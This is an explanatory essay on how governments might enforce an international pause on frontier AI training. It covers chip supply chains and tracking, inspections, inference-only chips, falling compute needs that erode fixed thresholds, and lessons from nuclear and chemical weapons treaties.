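A threshold fails if it measures the wrong thing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most laws assumed models improve through larger initial training runs, while companies were increasingly getting better results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Running a finished model, known as inference, doesn't count towards a limit on training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats training, post-training and inference as activities that governments may need to restrict separately. Limits on training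 also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists.

*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a higher threshold for banning AI models leaves less warning, because the models it permits help researchers build the next ones faster. The post borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran nuclear deal, whose negotiators wanted to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A threshold well below the dangerous level would leave more time, but would also forbid more harmless models.

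### Why enforcement starts with chips

Researchers can easily carry ideas across a border and copy code in seconds, but frontier training also needs a vast number of advanced chips, which few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

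Inspectors at a few dozen sites could count nearly every new chip, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. A chip factory is too large and complex to build in secret today.

This gives a lot of power to governments that don't have frontier developers, including those of the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan is a harder case because its factories are indispensable to the plan, but China doesn't recognise its government. The negotiators would need a way to bind Taiwan without signing a treaty with it.

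Control of the supply chain may also weaken. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more companies, or if AI chips could be made without enormous factories, a possibility it considers speculative. China is already trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. AI Central reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC planned to double its capacity for one generation of advanced chips in 2026 and was running trials of the next, using older printing machines for both.

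### Finding the chips already sold

*The Closing Window* considers new chips much easier to track than those that companies have already sold. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian is more optimistic about finding chips already sold. He says a business that buys $10 million of computers will tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. That should work well for companies, but less well for a government that wants to hide its own chips, since it also controls the tax office.

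American export controls show how buyers can get around restrictions on chips. According to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, a market in high-end NVIDIA chips emerged in Shenzhen, while Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly rented computing power from cloud companies abroad. DeepSeek reportedly stockpiled chips before the restrictions began. According to Fudan University, members of Congress tried to close some of these gaps in May 2025 with bills that would require controlled chips to report their location. This would help find smuggled chips if the new owners couldn't disable the location check.

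Even a very good census of AI chips would miss many of them. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million NVIDIA B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei. A census that found 99% of the American chips would miss the equivalent of about 69,000 B300s, which is more than the low estimate for Huawei's output.

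Those 69,000 chips would be less dangerous spread across a thousand offices than in one building. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park. But *The Closing Window* lists distributed training, which spreads the work over several sites, among the developments that could weaken governments' control.

### Checking what the chips are doing

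Most declared chips would stay in use, because a ban on training wouldn't stop people using existing models. Inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. One way is to limit the connections between chips, since training a frontier model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer's question needs far fewer. Companies would have to accept these limits and let inspectors check that nobody had removed them.

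Fithian concedes that the equipment for doing this reliably isn't finished. It also works only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results on its large, monitored ones. Inspectors might see a training run that stayed within the limit and not realise that it used a forbidden method.

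Research is harder to police than training because it needs less hardware. One option is to use filters to check everything people ask AI models, and every answer, for signs of forbidden work. The filters would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster in the world to give much confidence in compliance. They would also subject people who have never used a frontier model to the monitoring that Fable's users already dislike.

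### Putting inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for better technology to enforce a slowdown. They could place American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read work logs and internal messages. OpenAI's outside assessors have much less access, and none can read its Slack messages.

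Companies would have good reason to resist these inspections, because an inspector who understands the work well enough to spot a violation can also learn to copy it, and half of the inspectors would work for a rival country. Inspections are also best suited to known laboratories, since intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would have to find a secret one before anyone could inspect it.

A domestic pause could be simpler to enforce. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, describes one option, which is to make companies use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. This would stop training and end the internal use of unreleased models, which a ban on training alone would allow. Officials would mainly have to check that every chip was serving customers. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until rules that would let training resume are ready.

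### Responding before it is too late

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both comply, so neither pulls ahead. But they keep adding computing power throughout the pause, so each year a country that decided to cheat could make a secret advance in less time.

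A pause that lets chip production continue gets more fragile every year. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a secret advance would take 12 months in 2035, inspectors would need three months to notice it, and governments would need another three to respond. That would leave six months to spare. If the computing power available to a cheat doubled every year, the advance would take six months in 2036, leaving no time to spare, and three months in 2037, so it would be complete by the time inspectors noticed.

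The available penalties are also slow. Cutting off a country's supply of chips doesn't affect the chips it already has. The commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil require safety tests and audits for access to their combined markets. This could influence a company that wants customers there, but would hardly affect a military laboratory, which doesn't sell to the public.

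Writing in Mint with an economist colleague, Fithian and the philosopher Holliday argue that governments should see themselves as playing a repeated game, in which the immediate gain from cheating may be smaller than the future losses when cooperation collapses. This is persuasive if the game continues, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would have little reason to worry about later rounds.

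China might also refuse to take part. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that Chinese researchers were resisting calls for a slowdown and wanted targeted safeguards instead. An American pause might still slow China, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. If so, the United States could probably slow down for a while without losing its lead, but it couldn't stop for ten years.

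### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause that would get stronger as hardware was replaced. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but restrict the operations needed to train a new one. Makers could also design these chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would monitor the older chips until inference-only chips replaced them.

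Holliday and his colleagues estimate that such a pause could last a decade or more. They assume that the United States and China, even without trusting each other, both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. They also assume that governments can find most existing chips and strictly monitor chip factories, and that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

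The hardwired pause would hurt companies less than a ban on using AI, because they could keep selling access to approved models. Companies with large computing commitments will fight any rule that leaves their data centres idle, and *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors who paid for rapid progress would still be disappointed by the pause.

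A simple version of an inference-only chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with one of Meta's small open models permanently built in. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, many times more than a general-purpose chip running the same model, but nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. Such chips are hard to sell today because a better model soon makes them obsolete, a problem that a pause would remove.

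The model built into the HC1 is much smaller than a frontier model, though. It has 8 billion parameters, and Reflection's Beam has about 63 times as many. The HC1 also accepts adapters, small additions that change how the model behaves. An owner could use one to correct a fault discovered after the chip was made, or perhaps to weaken a safeguard.

Inference-only chips wouldn't end AI research either. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* explains that automated research needs inference capacity to run the AI researchers and training capacity for their experiments. The hardwired pause would remove most training capacity but leave plenty for inference. Holliday is probably right that a model couldn't train its own successor on these chips, but the model might still help someone with a hidden stock of older chips use them more efficiently.

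The proposal names several of the dangers. The census may be incomplete, and American or Chinese leaders may run out of patience. Developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevent it. The estimate of a decade also depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and this may be the weakest part of the case.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

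*Value of the same computation = g^t*

A legal limit of 10²⁵ operations therefore permits better models every year, and anyone evading the limit needs fewer chips each year to train a model of the same quality. The table starts from the 100,000 chips that Fithian mentions for Astra and shows how many would be needed three years later to produce an equally good model in the same number of months.

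| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Value of the same computation after three years | Chips needed to match Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | about 3,700 |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | about 460 |
| 16 times | 4,096 times as much | about 24 |

The lowest of these rates is close to the past trend. Researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a rate of six is just above the range. A rate of 16 would mean halving every three months, and is better treated as a warning about what could happen if AI took over much of the research.

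All these figures are uncertain because a method's effect on efficiency varies with how it is used. It may save a lot of computation in a large training run and none in a small one, or help more with mathematics than with conversation. Developers also keep many of their methods secret.

A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to hold models to the same level of ability. If it became 16 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹. A lower limit would catch more of the ordinary projects at universities and businesses, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that people could more easily obtain enough chips for a smaller cluster outside the agreement, but finds no particular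 cluster size at which tracking would suddenly stop working.

A ban would probably slow these gains, since researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a method works at scale, and investors would have less reason to fund the research. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also limit research to slow them further. But people could still run small experiments and use existing models to help design them.

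The rate of efficiency improvement matters a great deal over ten years. If efficiency kept improving threefold every year, someone could in theory match Astra with two chips by the end of the decade. If a ban cut the rate to 1.5, it would still take about 1,700. The first figure is probably too low, because improvements presumably run into limits at some point. But even in the second case, inspectors would be looking for a cluster that fits in an ordinary warehouse. A ten-year pause is plausible only if it also slows research a great deal, or if it aims to stop models far beyond Astra and a few secret models at Astra's level would be tolerable.

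### Models that already exist

A ban on training would not remove models that already exist. A state could order websites to take down open models such as Beam, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

Someone might also steal a closed model. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another post on LessWrong, argues that leaked weights, like published ones, can't be recalled, and cites RAND's conclusion that no laboratory is close to having the security it would need against the most capable states. A ban would make theft more tempting, because a country that couldn't legally train a frontier model could still steal one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters and says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

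Developers can also improve existing models by giving them better tools, letting them reason for longer, or putting them through more post-training. When Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model, it continued smaller research projects, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for part of the delay. The draft agreement's separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent such improvements, but a company can build better tools without training anything.

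Controls on inference would cover some of these activities. Once inference-only chips had replaced older chips, a thief might have nowhere to run a large stolen model, because the new chips would run only approved models. Until then, the older chips would run almost any model. Even after the replacement, the controls would not cover small open models, since some of them run on a laptop.

### Two treaties on weapons of mass destruction

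The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons take opposite approaches to equality. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, all members make the same promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons.

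| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who may keep the weapons | Five states, which promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith | Nobody |
| Verification | International inspectors check nuclear material in the states without weapons | Inspectors visit declared sites, and any member can request a surprise inspection of another |
| Permitted uses | Peaceful nuclear energy | Industry, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons |
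| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice |
| Record | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The nuclear treaty has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. But the treaty's inequality has weakened it. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory, and countries without the bomb complain that the five countries allowed to keep it have been slow to disarm. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

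The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, but compliance still isn't perfect. No member has ever requested a surprise inspection, the convention's strongest inspection power, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a true one might lead to a confrontation. A similar power in an AI treaty would need someone willing to use it within weeks.

An AI ban modelled on the nuclear treaty would give states selective access, because the countries that already have frontier models could keep training them while all others would be forbidden to start. A ban modelled on the chemical convention would be universal, but it would be harder to achieve than the comparison suggests. Governments gave up chemical weapons after their armies had come to regard them as not very useful, whereas advanced AI has military uses and may also be worth trillions of dollars.

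Verification is also harder for AI than for chemical or nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a tank of nerve agent, but a developer who deletes a model's weights in front of them may have another copy. Permitted and forbidden work often use the same chips. And the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by about two thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

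The 1987 missile agreement is a more encouraging precedent in one way, because two hostile powers accepted inspectors at sensitive military sites. But those inspectors counted large objects that both sides had agreed to destroy. The agreement also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

### Exemptions

Governments will want exemptions from any ban, and defence ministries will probably ask first. They can argue that they need advanced AI to protect against a country that cheats. If the United States put 1% of the chips it produces in 2026, or about 69,000, into exempt military laboratories, China couldn't tell whether the chips were running defensive simulations or training a new frontier model, and would ask for the same exemption. The ban would then apply to the public in both countries while their militaries kept competing to develop more powerful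 AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each country to hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. This exemption is tolerable because the permitted amount stays fixed. But a model trained by an exempt laboratory can run on as many machines as its owner has, so a small exemption for training could lead to unlimited use. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit both the number of chips the laboratory gets and what happens to the model after training.

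Exemptions for research are easier to defend, particularly if the research is on making AI safe. The Berkeley paper suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use chips capable of training AI models for declared and transparent work. But somebody would have to choose the researchers, and well-known universities would probably have the advantage again.

Whether this mattered would depend largely on what the preserve did with its results. If it published its findings and destroyed the weights under inspection, researchers elsewhere would benefit without having used the model. If the host country kept the weights, it would have the strongest model in the world, and the treaty would stop anyone else from building one as strong.
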